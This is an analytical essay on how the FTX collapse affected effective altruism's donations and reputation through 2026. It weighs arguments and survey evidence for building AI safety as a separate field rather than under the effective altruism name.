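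This was an informal judgment by people with good reason to hope it was true, but GiveWell's accounts can be used to check it for global health. GiveWell's work is closely tied to the movement, though its name is not, and it raises money only for health and development. Its reporting years run from February to January. The totals for 2021 and 2022 come from GiveWell (2023), and the rest come from its report the following year.

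| Year | Total raised | Open Philanthropy | All other donors | Identified donors giving through GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $595m | $300m | about $295m | 41,862 |
| 2022 | $603m | $350m | $253m | 36,020 |
| 2023 | $355m | $100m | $255m | 31,910 |

Total giving fell by 41% in 2023. Open Philanthropy's decision to give $250 million less accounts for the entire drop, and the other donors gave slightly more than the year before.

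The FTX collapse may have contributed to Open Philanthropy's decision. With the Future Fund gone, more AI and pandemic groups were presumably asking Open Philanthropy for money, and whatever it gave them couldn't also buy bed nets. However, the $100 million matched what it gave in 2020, before two unusually generous years. If the collapse did contribute, malaria charities lost money because they shared a donor with AI safety, and using a different name wouldn't have prevented that.

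The figures for other donors are less reassuring than the total. Existing donors gave 13% more in 2023, but money from new donors halved, from $41.2 million to $20.5 million. The number of identified donors fell by 11%, close to the decline at EA Funds.

GiveWell also raised less than it expected. In April 2023 it estimated a 10% chance of raising less than $260 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and it raised $255 million. In the comments on *GiveWell raised less than its 10th percentile forecast in 2023*, one forum user thought FTX might have put off new donors, particularly rich ones, who tend to do more research before they give. Another pointed out that most of the fall in the number of new donors had already happened in GiveWell's 2022 year. But that year included the Christmas after the bankruptcy, when many people gave, so FTX could have affected it too.

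The timing still makes FTX an unlikely main cause. Money from new donors fell only about 5% in the year that included that Christmas and halved the year after, whereas the trouble at EA Funds began immediately. GiveWell said it had been too optimistic about growth, but it made that forecast five months after the bankruptcy, when it could already have allowed for the scandal. Some donors may also have gone elsewhere. The German giving platform Effektiv Spenden raised nearly 50% more in 2023 than in 2022, and Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands more than tripled its total from a small base. Some of these platforms pass money on to charities that GiveWell recommends, so their donors may still have been following its advice.

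### Animals and AI

There is less evidence about farm animal charities. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics* reports that the organization had more effect on donations in its 2024–25 financial year than ever before. That's a good sign for the cause, but it doesn't show whether animal charities lost donors in 2023, because the record came two years after the collapse.

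The Animal Welfare Fund is part of EA Funds, so it has kept its connection to effective altruism. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that the fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This suggests that, at least by 2025, the connection wasn't stopping donors who cared about animals. CEA thinks having a full-time head made a large difference, and hopes to repeat this with the other funds.

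GiveWell has tens of thousands of donors and publishes a total every year, but AI safety has no equivalent. One of the few regular series of donation figures covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety and related work. The fund raised about $1.3 million in the first eight months of 2023 and another $875,000 in September alone. There are so few large gifts that one donor's decision can change the whole trend, so the figures are very weak evidence of what donors in general thought.

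The clearest damage to AI safety in 2022 and 2023 was the loss of grants that FTX never paid or that its estate reclaimed. Any group with the same donor would have had those losses, whatever it called itself. Some supporters stepped in, as they did for ARC. So AI safety groups could have lost a great deal of money even if the scandal drove away no donors other than FTX.

### What the donation figures leave open

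CEA's informal judgment holds up reasonably well on this check for global health, at least in dollars. But some blame may still have spread to GiveWell. Some donors may have left because of FTX while others, who had been giving to the movement's own projects, switched to bed nets as a safer choice. These effects could have cancelled out in the total. Xu found that a charity can gain from a similar charity's scandal, so this possibility is more than theoretical.

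GiveWell and EA Funds also differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to isolate the effect of a name. GiveWell was much larger and had published research on its charities for years, while donors to community building rely mostly on the people who run it, whom FTX had embarrassed. GiveWell might therefore have done better even if it had been called "Effective Altruism Global Health". Many of its donors may also never have heard of effective altruism, and so would have had no reason to blame GiveWell for FTX.

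A better test would follow individual donors. GiveWell could ask former donors why they stopped giving, or compare donors who first heard of it through effective altruism with donors who found it some other way. If the first group left at a much higher rate after November 2022, the connection with effective altruism would be the likely reason. Yearly totals can't show this difference, and for AI safety they show little.

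### The recovery to 2026

Most of CEA's programmes shrank moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew in 2025. The figures below come from CEA, except those for pledges. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports the growth in pledges, and the 2024 pledge number is calculated backwards from it.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at EA Global conferences | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
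| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| New 10% pledges | about 870 | 1,080 | +24% |
| People who logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Forum users who read at least 20 posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | Almost none |

Some of this growth came from CEA offering more. It held nine of its smaller "summit" events in 2025, up from three in 2024, and promoted EA Global harder by email. More people will come to more events even if the movement's reputation stays the same. The forum, which had always been open to everyone, hardly grew. But CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so higher spending alone doesn't explain the extra attendance. The newsletter had also begun growing again and had almost 64,000 subscribers in early 2026.

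Giving What We Can reached 10,000 pledgers in August 2025 (Giving What We Can, *August News*, 2025). A running total rises even in a bad year, so new pledges are a better measure of recovery. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) set a target of about 1,500 new pledges in 2026, which Klijnstra (2026) said on the forum would roughly match the organisation's largest growth ever. New pledges in 2025, three years after FTX failed, were therefore still more than a quarter below their best level.

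Giving by GiveWell's donors recovered sooner. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $307 million in 2024, 20% more than the year before. GiveWell (2026) reports a record total of $616 million for 2025, although that is only 2% above 2022 before adjusting for inflation. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* attributes the growth largely to returning donors, who gave 77% more than in 2024. Governments were cutting foreign aid in 2025, which gave donors an urgent reason to help that was unrelated to FTX. Other organisations that raise money for effective charities were growing too. About ten moved more than $10 million each in 2024, up from about seven in 2023, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem (MCF 2025 memo)*.

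The dependence on one very large donor remained. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). An increase that large can make many causes look healthy at once, whatever the public or smaller donors think of them.

In November 2026, while the Trump administration was attacking the movement, Zachary Robinson of CEA told the news agency AFP, "We're on an up right now", in the article eNCA republished. He pointed to attendance at EA Global in New York the month before. Robinson runs the organisation that puts on the conference, so he isn't neutral, but the 2025 figures support him.

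Hiring was slower to recover. CEA began 2025 with one person working full-time on communications, wanted seven by the end of the year, and finished with three. It gives several reasons, including a small pool of suitable people, but also writes that damage to the name, "real and imagined", made some candidates nervous. One candidate had avoided any job that would put effective altruism on her CV. Then she read an April Fools' post by a CEA employee that made fun of people who call themselves "EA-adjacent", felt embarrassed, and applied.

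## Why build AI safety under its own name?

After FTX failed, several leading members of the effective altruism movement proposed that AI safety should recruit and organise under its own name. They wanted more field-building, which brings people, money and institutions into one field, for instance through an AI safety conference or student group. The alternative was principles-first community building, which introduces people to the ideas of effective altruism and lets them choose a cause.

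Arden Koehler (2023), who worked at 80,000 Hours, collected the arguments in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se*. She guessed that a modest shift towards single causes was right, but thought people overrated some of the reasons for it. The last column below, added here, shows whether each reason depends on FTX.

| Reason to build single causes instead | Koehler's view of it | Does it depend on FTX? |
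|---|---|---|
| The effective altruism name is damaged | Some reason, but not a strong one | Yes |
| The movement may attract or embolden people like Bankman-Fried | Fairly weak | FTX is the main evidence |
| The movement has too many competing interests | Mostly weak | No |
| Some causes now look far more pressing than others | Strong, if the confidence is justified | No |
| An AI catastrophe may come soon | Strong, if true, but mainly for AI safety | No |
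| AI safety and pandemic prevention have become easier to build | Strong | No |
| The bundle of causes confuses people and invites attack | Not strong | Partly |
| Building effective altruism isn't going well anyway | False | Partly |

The reasons Koehler called strong would all have applied if FTX had been an honest company.

### How much was the name worth by 2023?

Koehler doubted that headlines and a few months of Twitter showed what the public thought. She wanted figures such as blog subscriptions and applications for career advice, and her impression in June 2023 was that these were holding up. That was too optimistic, since by October the movement's newsletter was losing subscribers and new 10% pledges were down about 70%. She also pointed out that members had been talking about AI risk before it was a mainstream worry, so it was an odd time to drop the label.

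Ryan Carey was much gloomier in *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, which he largely wrote in February 2023. He imagined a member asking a potential recruit whether they had heard of effective altruism. The recruit asks if that's the thing that donated $1 billion before FTX defrauded people of $10 billion, and the member has no answer. Carey also thought growing the movement could now hurt people who worked in policy, because more of them would have a link to it that could damage their careers.

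Many of the people Carey talked to cared mainly about existential risk and promoted effective altruism as a way to get others to work on it. He found it surprising that anyone should need a detour through moral philosophy and global health, but they gave him three reasons:

- Effective altruism was unusually persuasive.
- The danger from AI sounded too strange to raise directly.
- People who came to AI through effective altruism could be trusted to do the work well.

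Carey thought FTX had weakened the first reason and also the third, since an interest in effective altruism was now a less reliable sign of good judgement or character. The second had weakened independently of FTX, because of AI's progress and books such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities gave the best reply to Carey, who had written of the movement's "reputational collapse". Moss cited surveys that had found fairly limited damage, and he questioned whether AI safety had a better reputation than effective altruism. FTX had funded long-term causes, so the scandal might have hurt them at least as much as it hurt effective altruism. A new field with the same leaders and donors could also look like a rebrand, and Carey himself thought that renaming the movement would be deceptive.

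Carey replied that only one of his reasons depended on the word "collapse". He also expected the public to hear much more about FTX from an upcoming trial, a book by Michael Lewis and as many as nine film and television projects. Another commenter recalled that public interest in Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, rose sharply only when podcasts and documentaries appeared, years after the company was exposed. The worry was sensible, but it hadn't come true by early 2025, when the Pulse survey found that slightly fewer Americans said they had heard of FTX than in 2024.

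The damage to the name gave AI safety groups a reason to avoid it with some audiences, especially policy staff, but it was a weaker reason to expect a different name to do better.

### The trouble with a bundle

Holden Karnofsky, who had been among those warned about Bankman-Fried in 2018, wrote in early 2023 that he no longer thought the effective altruism brand was great for wide public outreach (his remarks are collected in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*). Grouping global health, catastrophic risks and longtermism under one name made sense to him, but he said many people found it confusing. He also found the name self-righteous and, "for lack of a better term, punchable". He wanted to keep it for people like himself, who are willing to spend a lot of time deciding which problem to work on. But he doubted that it would attract most of the people who could help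 with AI or pandemics, and thought it was probably better to build professional networks around each cause.

Koehler also quoted an internal message from a colleague she called Niel, almost certainly Niel Bowerman, who represented 80,000 Hours in a working group on the same question. He worried that putting the causes together drew attention to the claim that some matter more than others, which he thought was part of why the movement was so easy to attack. If one group said only that it wanted powerful AI to go well, and another talked only about pandemics, more people could ignore the arguments about longtermism and ranking causes. For example, a congressional aide who wants AI companies to test their models does not need an opinion on whether malaria matters less.

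Niel also argued that bundling makes it more likely that "PR problems in one area spread to others". The Oxfam figures suggest he was right about the direction of this reputational spillover effect, though a new name would not have changed AI safety's donors or staff.

Koehler replied that the urge to find the best ways of doing good was one of the movement's most attractive features. Ranking causes is confrontational, but it also makes effective altruism interesting, and favourable articles often seemed fascinated by it. She suspected that some people had become less willing to face criticism after FTX, and thought that standing up for what you believe sometimes exposes you to attack. She admitted that she might be overrating the appeal of these questions because they had attracted her.

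Koehler and Karnofsky may both be right, but about different people. Someone choosing a career may enjoy debating whether AI matters more than malaria, while an engineer who already works on AI has less use for that debate. This is a reason for doing both outreach that compares causes and outreach specific to AI, roughly as Karnofsky proposed.

Even when causes are separate, a lot of spillover can also happen within a cause. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, later complained on the forum about work on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He thought it encouraged people to believe that AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. By Niel's reasoning, AI safety might then need to split again.

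A related complaint was that effective altruism had become exhausting to work with because so many people had a stake in it. Koehler suspected that this motivated some supporters of separation more than they realised. She expected any field that mattered to acquire its own competing interests, though perhaps fewer at first. If the close-knit community was the tiring part, the movement could become less of a community without splitting up by cause.

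### Would a new name prevent another FTX?

Carey thought some ideas common in the movement, which he called "risky beneficentrism", encourage dangerous behaviour. They are a large appetite for risk, a focus on the scale of benefits, a readiness to act alone, permission to break social norms, and a disregard for side effects. He saw all of them in Bankman-Fried. A lightly governed company in the Bahamas whose business resembled gambling might have alarmed outsiders, but members saw it as a bold attempt to do a lot of good.

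One reply estimated the movement's share of the blame. By its figures, effective altruism had about 10,000 members in a world of very roughly 10 billion people, or one person in a million, but had produced about one in ten of history's worst frauds. That would make members 100,000 times as likely as other people to commit such a fraud.

Another commenter thought this absurd, arguing that the size of a fraud is largely luck and that it makes more sense to count people who are able and willing to commit company-scale fraud. The commenter guessed that finance alone produces at least a dozen such people a year, while the movement had produced one ever.

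This objection shrinks the ratio less than it seems to. A dozen cases a year over the movement's 13 years is 156 people out of 8 billion, which implies about 0.0002 in a group of 10,000. The movement's one case is still about 5,000 times that. But hardly anyone in the world gets to run a financial company, and the movement was full of well-educated young people whom it had encouraged to earn a lot of money. A fair comparison would be with similar people outside the movement, and one case is too few to tell whether the movement would look unusual beside them.

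The same commenter who wanted less guilt compared the movement to someone who lends out a car that is then used as the getaway vehicle in a robbery. The owner, in this comparison, helped cause the crime but was guilty mainly of misjudging the borrower's character. Others replied that the movement's leaders had talked Bankman-Fried into earning to give and that its members had supplied most of Alameda's early money and talent. Both accounts could be true, since the movement could have been a victim of the fraud and also have made it easier to commit.

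If effective altruism did help to cause the fraud, renaming AI safety would not fix the underlying problem. Carey accepted this, and expected an AI safety community founded by effective altruists to have many of the same problems unless it took steps to avoid them. He thought it could be worse in one respect, because people who believe that AI could kill everyone can fairly easily justify extreme actions, such as trying to harm AI researchers. Koehler likewise guessed that enormous stakes and ambitions attract people like Bankman-Fried more than an open choice of cause does, so that a movement to save the world from a pandemic would attract them about as much as effective altruism does. Karnofsky came to value community building less after FTX, and he said that this applied to communities for single causes too.

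Carey still favoured a fresh start, because a new community could set different rules. He wanted it to behave more like a profession. Companies seldom send junior staff on intensive retreats far from their friends, they have rules about sleeping with subordinates, and they don't usually excuse misconduct because somebody shares their values. In his plan, AI safety researchers, pandemic specialists and global health researchers would each have a professional network, and a separate network of donors and grant evaluators would fund them. People could belong to several networks, and research leaders would still give talks at universities to attract students. The networks would not have a common brand, student chapters or a shared identity.

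JWS, a forum user, doubted that this would work, because people who organise around ideas tend to develop brands and group loyalties whether or not they intend to. Moss thought good conduct might be harder to maintain across several small fields than in one movement.

Carey's rules for staff, conflicts of interest and boards are the useful part of his proposal, and effective altruism could adopt them without changing its name. Starting again under a new name might make the rules easier to introduce, but it might also lead the new group to assume it no longer had the problem.

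### Five times as many applications

The most concrete evidence for separate recruitment came from universities. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Kuhan Jeyapragasan (2023), who had earlier run an effective altruism group at Stanford, described a year of helping to run AI safety groups around Boston. At MIT, the AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as the effective altruism programmes, with similar outreach. Around two dozen winners and top performers in international science and research competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, along with students who had significant research experience, while very few such people joined the effective altruism programmes. He reported a similar pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though he guessed the ratios were slightly lower. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest, with little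 overlap between the two audiences.

Jeyapragasan gave several explanations. A group that studies AI teaches students something useful for their careers, and it gives professors and graduate students a reason to come. Many people who work full-time on preventing an AI catastrophe aren't mainly motivated by impartial concern for others or for future generations. Separate groups can also rent offices or pay organisers without having to defend the expense as charity. He didn't think memories of FTX explained much, because most students seemed to see it as a story about cryptocurrency.

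A fivefold difference is large, but the programmes differed in subject as well as name. They ran in the year ChatGPT came out, when a course on AI would probably have been popular whoever offered it. Only a randomised test could separate the effect of the name from that of the subject. MIT also has many computer science students, so the ratio might be very different at a university with a strong philosophy department.

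Jeyapragasan acknowledged that applications are only the first step. Effective altruism groups had a longer record of changing people's careers, and he expected many of the most valuable AI safety researchers had joined the movement first and moved to AI later. He was also unsure how much outreach the field would need once AI was widely covered in the news.

More seriously, some recruits might end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. Commenters knew people who had come through AI safety groups, failed to find a safety job and gone to work on capabilities. One guessed that the groups still produced about 20 times as much safety research as capabilities research, but another thought this far too optimistic. Jeyapragasan thought outreach could be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, because so many people were already racing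 to build AI. A funder who thought the speed of AI progress was a large part of the danger would have good reason to reject such a low bar.

Even so, recruiting directly has an advantage whatever the exact ratios are. People can want AI to be safe because they fear for their families or find the engineering interesting, and asking them to accept a philosophy first will drive some of them away for no benefit. An AI safety researcher who wasn't a longtermist wrote on the forum that the field already had other non-longtermists and could attract more.

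### How sure must anyone be that AI comes first?

Koehler thought the real disagreement might be about how confident people are that they know the best cause. An open search is valuable when people are unsure. Someone convinced that AI matters far more than anything else has much less use for a movement that keeps searching, and might prefer to spend the money on AI safety researchers whether or not there had been a scandal.

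But the convinced person may be wrong. Rob Gledhill (2023), who worked with CEA's groups team, welcomed AI safety groups in *Why EA Community building* but pointed out that the risks might not appear as members expected, in which case they would be glad to have kept a network of people who cared about the wider ideas. In August 2023 the organisers of an upcoming leaders' meeting asked invitees how likely it was that some neglected cause deserved over a fifth of the movement's resources. The median answer was 10% and the average 26%, though several respondents complained that the question was badly defined. Even a 10% chance of having missed a cause that large is a good reason to keep some people looking for one.

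A commenter on Koehler's post argued that a movement for AI safety alone looks better if transformative AI is less than ten years away. If it is more than 30 years away, the commenter thought effective altruism looks better, because priorities will change over several decades and new recruits will have time to recruit others. The commenter thought both possibilities deserved attention, and imagined some people spending the next ten years on AI and then switching.

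According to the same comment, an 18-year-old probably needs at least five years of preparation before contributing much to AI safety. If the critical period is the next ten years, half of it will have passed by then, so AI safety groups have less to gain from teenagers than from people who already have the skills, which weakens the case for running such groups on campus.

Another commenter used speed to argue the opposite. If AI changes everything within a year, people may suddenly need to drop their work and deal with a problem nobody has prepared for, such as AI systems that can suffer. A movement of people willing to switch could respond quickly. Over a century, the same problem would probably become an ordinary academic field on its own.

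This is a good objection to closing down the general movement, but a weak one to AI safety groups. A group of machine-learning engineers can be useful in a fast transition even if none of them would ever have changed cause. AI has also advanced quickly since 2023, which, by the first commenter's reasoning, strengthens the case for building the field directly.

### What the working group thought

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited some of the people who controlled the movement's money and institutions to discuss whether to shift its outreach towards single causes. The group consisted of Berger, Claire Zabel, James Snowden and a fourth employee from Open Philanthropy; Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA; Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours; and MacAskill. They met only twice, partly because they struggled to find disagreements that would change what anyone did. Afterwards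 they filled in an anonymous survey, scoring each item from 0 to 10. For proposals, 0 meant strong disagreement and 10 strong agreement, unless the table gives a different scale.

| Item | Scores |
|---|---|
| Members should avoid the term "effective altruism" | 0 to 3 |
| CEA should stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 1 to 3 |
| A conference on existential risk or AI risk should replace at least one EA Global | 7 to 9, average 7.9 |
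| Outreach should shift from effective altruism to its separate causes (5 = no change, 10 = shift all of it) | 6 to 8, and one 3 |
| Damage to the brand from FTX and related events (5 = moderate, 10 = catastrophic) | 3 to 6, average 4.5 |
| It's best to avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism for now | 6 to 8, and one 4 |
| CEA should rename the EA Forum | Three scores of 6 to 8, five of 1 to 4 |

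The members thought the damage was meaningful but not catastrophic. Nearly all of them wanted a larger share of outreach to focus on single causes, at least as an experiment. Several worried about going too far and cutting programmes with a strong record, and nobody wanted to abolish the name. They supported an AI conference mostly out of curiosity about how it would go, and agreed less on whether it should become permanent.

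They had gathered only a little evidence about how important audiences saw the movement, so 4.5 is an informed guess. All of them worked for organisations that funded, ran or studied effective altruism, which gave them reasons to want the name to survive. They also knew more than most about the donors and officials who might be avoiding it.

The survey also produced an argument for separation that is unrelated to FTX. Six of the eight agreed that a significant fraction of the movement's outreach problematically understated how much concern about existential risk motivated it. A student who signs up for a discussion of charity ought to know if the organisers mainly hope to produce AI researchers. An AI safety group avoids this problem because its name makes its purpose clear.

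Surveys of somewhat wider groups later in 2023 found milder support. Before the leaders' meeting, the organisers also surveyed invitees on whether the movement should focus more on building particular fields than on building effective altruism, and their agreement averaged 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 36 volunteers who answered a survey for ordinary members averaged 4.1, almost exactly neutral. But the leaders agreed more strongly (5.4) that most AI safety outreach should leave out effective altruist ideas, and that top universities should have separate student groups. Some ordinary members suggested an AI safety equivalent of CEA, and five worried that a close association with effective altruism would make the public sceptical of AI safety.

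One commenter on the working group's results had proposed separation before FTX collapsed, and thought the scandal was a minor influence compared with growing interest in AI. The scores are consistent with that view, since people who rated the damage below moderate still wanted to change how they recruited.

### Growing apart without a quarrel

*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) proposed a way to separate AI safety from effective altruism but gave little weight to the scandal. Using sketches of overlapping circles, Barnes suggested that AI safety should grow among people who already work in AI and machine learning, while effective altruism should grow in other causes and as a general movement. Ideally, effective altruism would then relate to AI safety as it already did to animal welfare and global health, which have their own institutions and many people who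 have never heard of effective altruism. He was very uncertain about this and asked for other views.

The philosopher Michael Plant, replying to Barnes's post, compared effective altruism to a university. People go there to learn what they could do, and most of them then leave and do it. Global health and animal welfare existed before the movement, so people who choose them have established fields to join, but AI safety largely developed within it. Plant expected AI safety to form its own institutions in time, and effective altruism to remain just as useful to the next group of students.

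Another commenter noted that the movement spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, equal to roughly 0.6% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health. A malaria specialist who feels out of place at a conference dominated by AI can therefore find plenty of colleagues elsewhere. The commenter had already met global health workers at EA Global who wondered whether the conference was still for them.

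For people who care about effective altruism as a whole, the best reason to give AI safety its own movement may be that AI safety could otherwise take over. MacAskill, in a comment that Barnes linked to, worried that it would "end up eating EA". Local groups could count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions, so they had an incentive to push everyone towards the same answer. He wanted much more money and effort to go into AI safety, but through its own movement, so that effective altruism could again be about an open question.

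Separation could also help AI safety recruit people. One person at EA Global in London in 2023 had already completed an AI safety fellowship but didn't know the conference covered AI safety until somebody suggested going. Someone with the same interests who never got that suggestion would probably not have gone.

Forum users were still linking to Barnes's post in 2025. In March, one linked to it in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

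## What is lost when each cause has its own institutions?

An AI safety organisation that leaves effective altruism's shared institutions has to run its own conferences and find its own recruits, and its staff will meet fewer people who work on other causes. Koehler favoured a modest shift towards single causes, but in *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* she also warned that people would find it harder to change fields, ideas would spread less easily between them, strange new causes would get less attention, and fewer people would ask whether a whole field was a mistake. Surveys of the movement's members give rough figures for a few of these losses, but most of the case rests on argument.

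### Lawyers, conferences and small causes

A charity lawyer costs about the same whether the charity works on one cause or four. Suppose a lawyer, an events team and a few careers advisers cost $600,000 a year. Four causes that share this staff pay $150,000 each, while a cause that hires its own pays the full $600,000. A cause with $50 million a year can easily cover the extra $450,000, but one with $500,000 can't.

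This exaggerates the saving from sharing institutions, because a conference for one cause is smaller and cheaper than a conference for four. Some of the saving at Effective Ventures was also a false economy, since it had one in-house lawyer for around a dozen projects when FTX failed. Nobody in this debate seems to have worked out how much sharing actually saves.

The forum post *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* proposes a compromise in which each cause gets its own version of CEA, while the general movement helps undecided people choose a cause and supports new fields. Its list of who advised donors, gave careers advice and brought people together in each field suggests what small causes would have to build. Animal welfare had one organisation for donors and another for careers, but little coordination. For biosecurity, the writer couldn't think of an organisation in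 any of these roles. Most organisations devoted to a single cause put research first and community building third or fourth, so community building often went badly or didn't happen.

AI safety now has far more institutional support of its own. Applications to MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer. AI safety could therefore probably manage without the shared institutions, and much of the loss would fall on the small causes that used the same lawyers and conferences.

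Sharing institutions doesn't guarantee that small causes do well, though. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 1,850 members rated causes. Only the ratings for AI risk and animal welfare had risen since 2022, while those for nuclear security, mental health and climate change had fallen since 2020. Still, for every cause on the list, at least half of the members thought it deserved significant resources. A nuclear security researcher would probably find fewer allies at a conference held only for AI safety.

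### Changing field

Koehler thinks many people wrongly believe they need to have worked in a field for a very long time before they can contribute to it. A shared movement weakens that belief, because someone in global health already knows people in AI safety and can ask them what the work involves.

Members seem to change their minds about causes often. Dullaghan (2020) reports in *EA Survey 2019 Series* that 42% of 1,944 members had changed their main cause since joining. Of those who named their original cause, 57% had started with global poverty. A small majority of those who had changed now put the long-term future first.

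But these are stated priorities, and someone can decide that AI matters most and still work for a malaria charity. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these people would have changed their minds anyway. Highly engaged members were more likely to have switched. They may have heard more good arguments or felt more pressure to agree with their friends, and the survey doesn't show which.

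A movement with several causes may also recruit people whom a single-cause movement would miss. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, asked members whether they would have joined if the movement had done little about the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% said they probably would have, and 31.5% said they probably wouldn't have. Some of the second group might have been just as happy in a group for their own cause, but the survey didn't ask about that.

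Ideas, like people, can move between fields. Koehler's example is how AI affects nuclear risk. An AI researcher may know how a model fails without knowing how a government decides whether a missile warning is real, and a nuclear specialist may have the opposite problem. She expects fewer people would work on such questions without general conferences and forums.

The forum user jackva described how researchers studying different causes influenced each other on a team at Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Colleagues pushed the global health researchers to take more risks and the climate researchers to compare climate change with other dangers. In the 2024 survey, members somewhat agreed that they had learned a lot from people with different priorities. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of the benefit, but it only records what people believe they learned.

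### Who can still change their mind?

Koehler's best point is that if the movement splits early, the first division of people among causes tends to last. Members often try to stay "up for grabs" instead of settling on a cause, so they can move to a field with a better argument.

Suppose 100 people join a movement, and 60 choose global health, 30 choose farm animals and 10 choose AI safety. Five years later, new evidence shows that AI safety should have had 40. In a shared movement, half of the other 90 people are still open to persuasion. If the evidence convinces two-thirds of those 45, 30 people move and AI safety reaches 40.

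If the three causes had separated at the start, the same 45 people would have found the evidence just as convincing, but they would have been at conferences on malaria and farming and never heard it. AI safety would still have 10 people. Growth alone wouldn't correct this. If every field grew by 10% a year, AI safety would have 16 people after five years, still a tenth of the total.

Separation would also preserve the opposite mistake. If too many people had chosen AI safety and no longer met anyone who worked on pandemics, few of them would hear a good argument for leaving. This possibility deserves more attention now that AI safety recruits so many people directly.

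The example assumes that people hear about other causes only through their own institutions. For AI, this stopped being true in 2023, when newspapers covered the subject constantly and students at MIT applied to AI safety programmes in large numbers. The assumption is more accurate for causes that newspapers ignore. Nobody has measured how many people causes fail to reach because their institutions are separate. To find out, researchers would have to spend several years tracking similar people who joined either general or single-cause groups, and see who changed field.

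### Ten years or thirty?

In a comment under Koehler's essay on 7 July 2023, MacAskill argued that the sooner advanced AI is expected, the stronger the case for a dedicated movement rather than effective altruism. He had come to take the possibility of its arrival within the next decade much more seriously, but he didn't want to ignore slower possibilities. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 10% chance that even "weakly general" AI would arrive only after 2050, and about a 20% chance that superintelligence would take more than 30 years after that.

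He thought a general movement's wider mix of skills would be useful over several decades because nobody could tell which skills the future would need. He also compared the movement's growth, with recruits recruiting others, to compound interest. He tried to quantify this but ran out of time.

Whether recruiting for a general movement eventually yields more people than recruiting specialists depends heavily on the movement's growth rate. Suppose the same money can recruit either 300 AI safety specialists or 100 general members who will work on whatever matters most when the time comes. The specialists recruit nobody, while the general membership grows by 10% a year. The general movement has 259 members after ten years, overtakes the specialists after about eleven and a half, and reaches 1,745 members after 30. At 5% growth, it needs more than 22 years to catch up. It never catches up if it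 stops growing, as several of its programmes did in 2023.

Ben West replied the next day that fast change makes adaptability worth more, and gave the example of AI systems that can suffer. He seems right about adaptability, since existing institutions need to respond in time. But relying on recruits to bring in more recruits takes years, however adaptable people are. Forecasts that change will come soon therefore weaken the case for growing a general movement more than the case for keeping one.

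Chris Leong questioned MacAskill's estimate that an 18-year-old needs at least five years to prepare for AI safety work, pointing out that this is less true of organising a petition or a protest.

### Who asks whether a field is worth it?

People inside a field seldom ask whether the field should exist. Koehler thinks the question is much harder to raise when nobody around them is trying to do the most good overall. Jackva added that fundraising makes it harder. An organisation that raises money for one cause has a strong reason to say the cause matters as much as ever, and would need a lot of evidence before saying it had become less important.

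In the same discussion, Jaime Sevilla warned instead that people who work on effective altruism in the abstract can easily fool themselves into thinking they are doing good, whereas people who work on a concrete problem soon find out when they are wrong. This is a good reason to have specialists, but they can get excellent feedback on whether a method works and still get very little on whether the problem deserves the effort.

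Koehler admitted that effective altruism had sometimes encouraged groupthink by accident, and expected separate fields to be worse. The FTX case makes that comparison less reassuring, because the movement's leaders dismissed repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried even though it had people from many causes who took pride in questioning assumptions. Including several causes in one movement doesn't help much if everyone admires the same donor. No study has compared how often general and single-cause groups change their minds when they should.

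### The later defences

The argument returned in 2025, when 80,000 Hours made AI its focus and AI safety groups were replacing effective altruism groups on some campuses. Matt Reardon, a writer on the EA Forum, worried that former effective altruists were softening their aims to gain influence that they intended to use against existential risk later. He feared that by then they might have colleagues who had never shared that aim. He had met impressive people who had finished an introductory AI safety course but seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

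Reardon also told a story, which he says he fictionalised, about a retreat of about 25 people run by a former effective altruism group under a neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected about 70%. Most of the audience for a talk on earning to give nodded politely. Because the story is fictionalised, its numbers illustrate his worry but aren't evidence for it. He accepted that many groups had good reasons to change their names.

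One reply suggested that the drift might happen through the pursuit of status. People in effective altruism can gain status by reducing existential risk, but in Washington or the technology industry they gain it through prestigious jobs and fashionable issues. Someone who moves from effective altruism into either setting may keep seeking status and gradually stop reducing the risk. This is plausible, though status had also misled people inside the shared movement, where Bankman-Fried had a lot of it in 2022.

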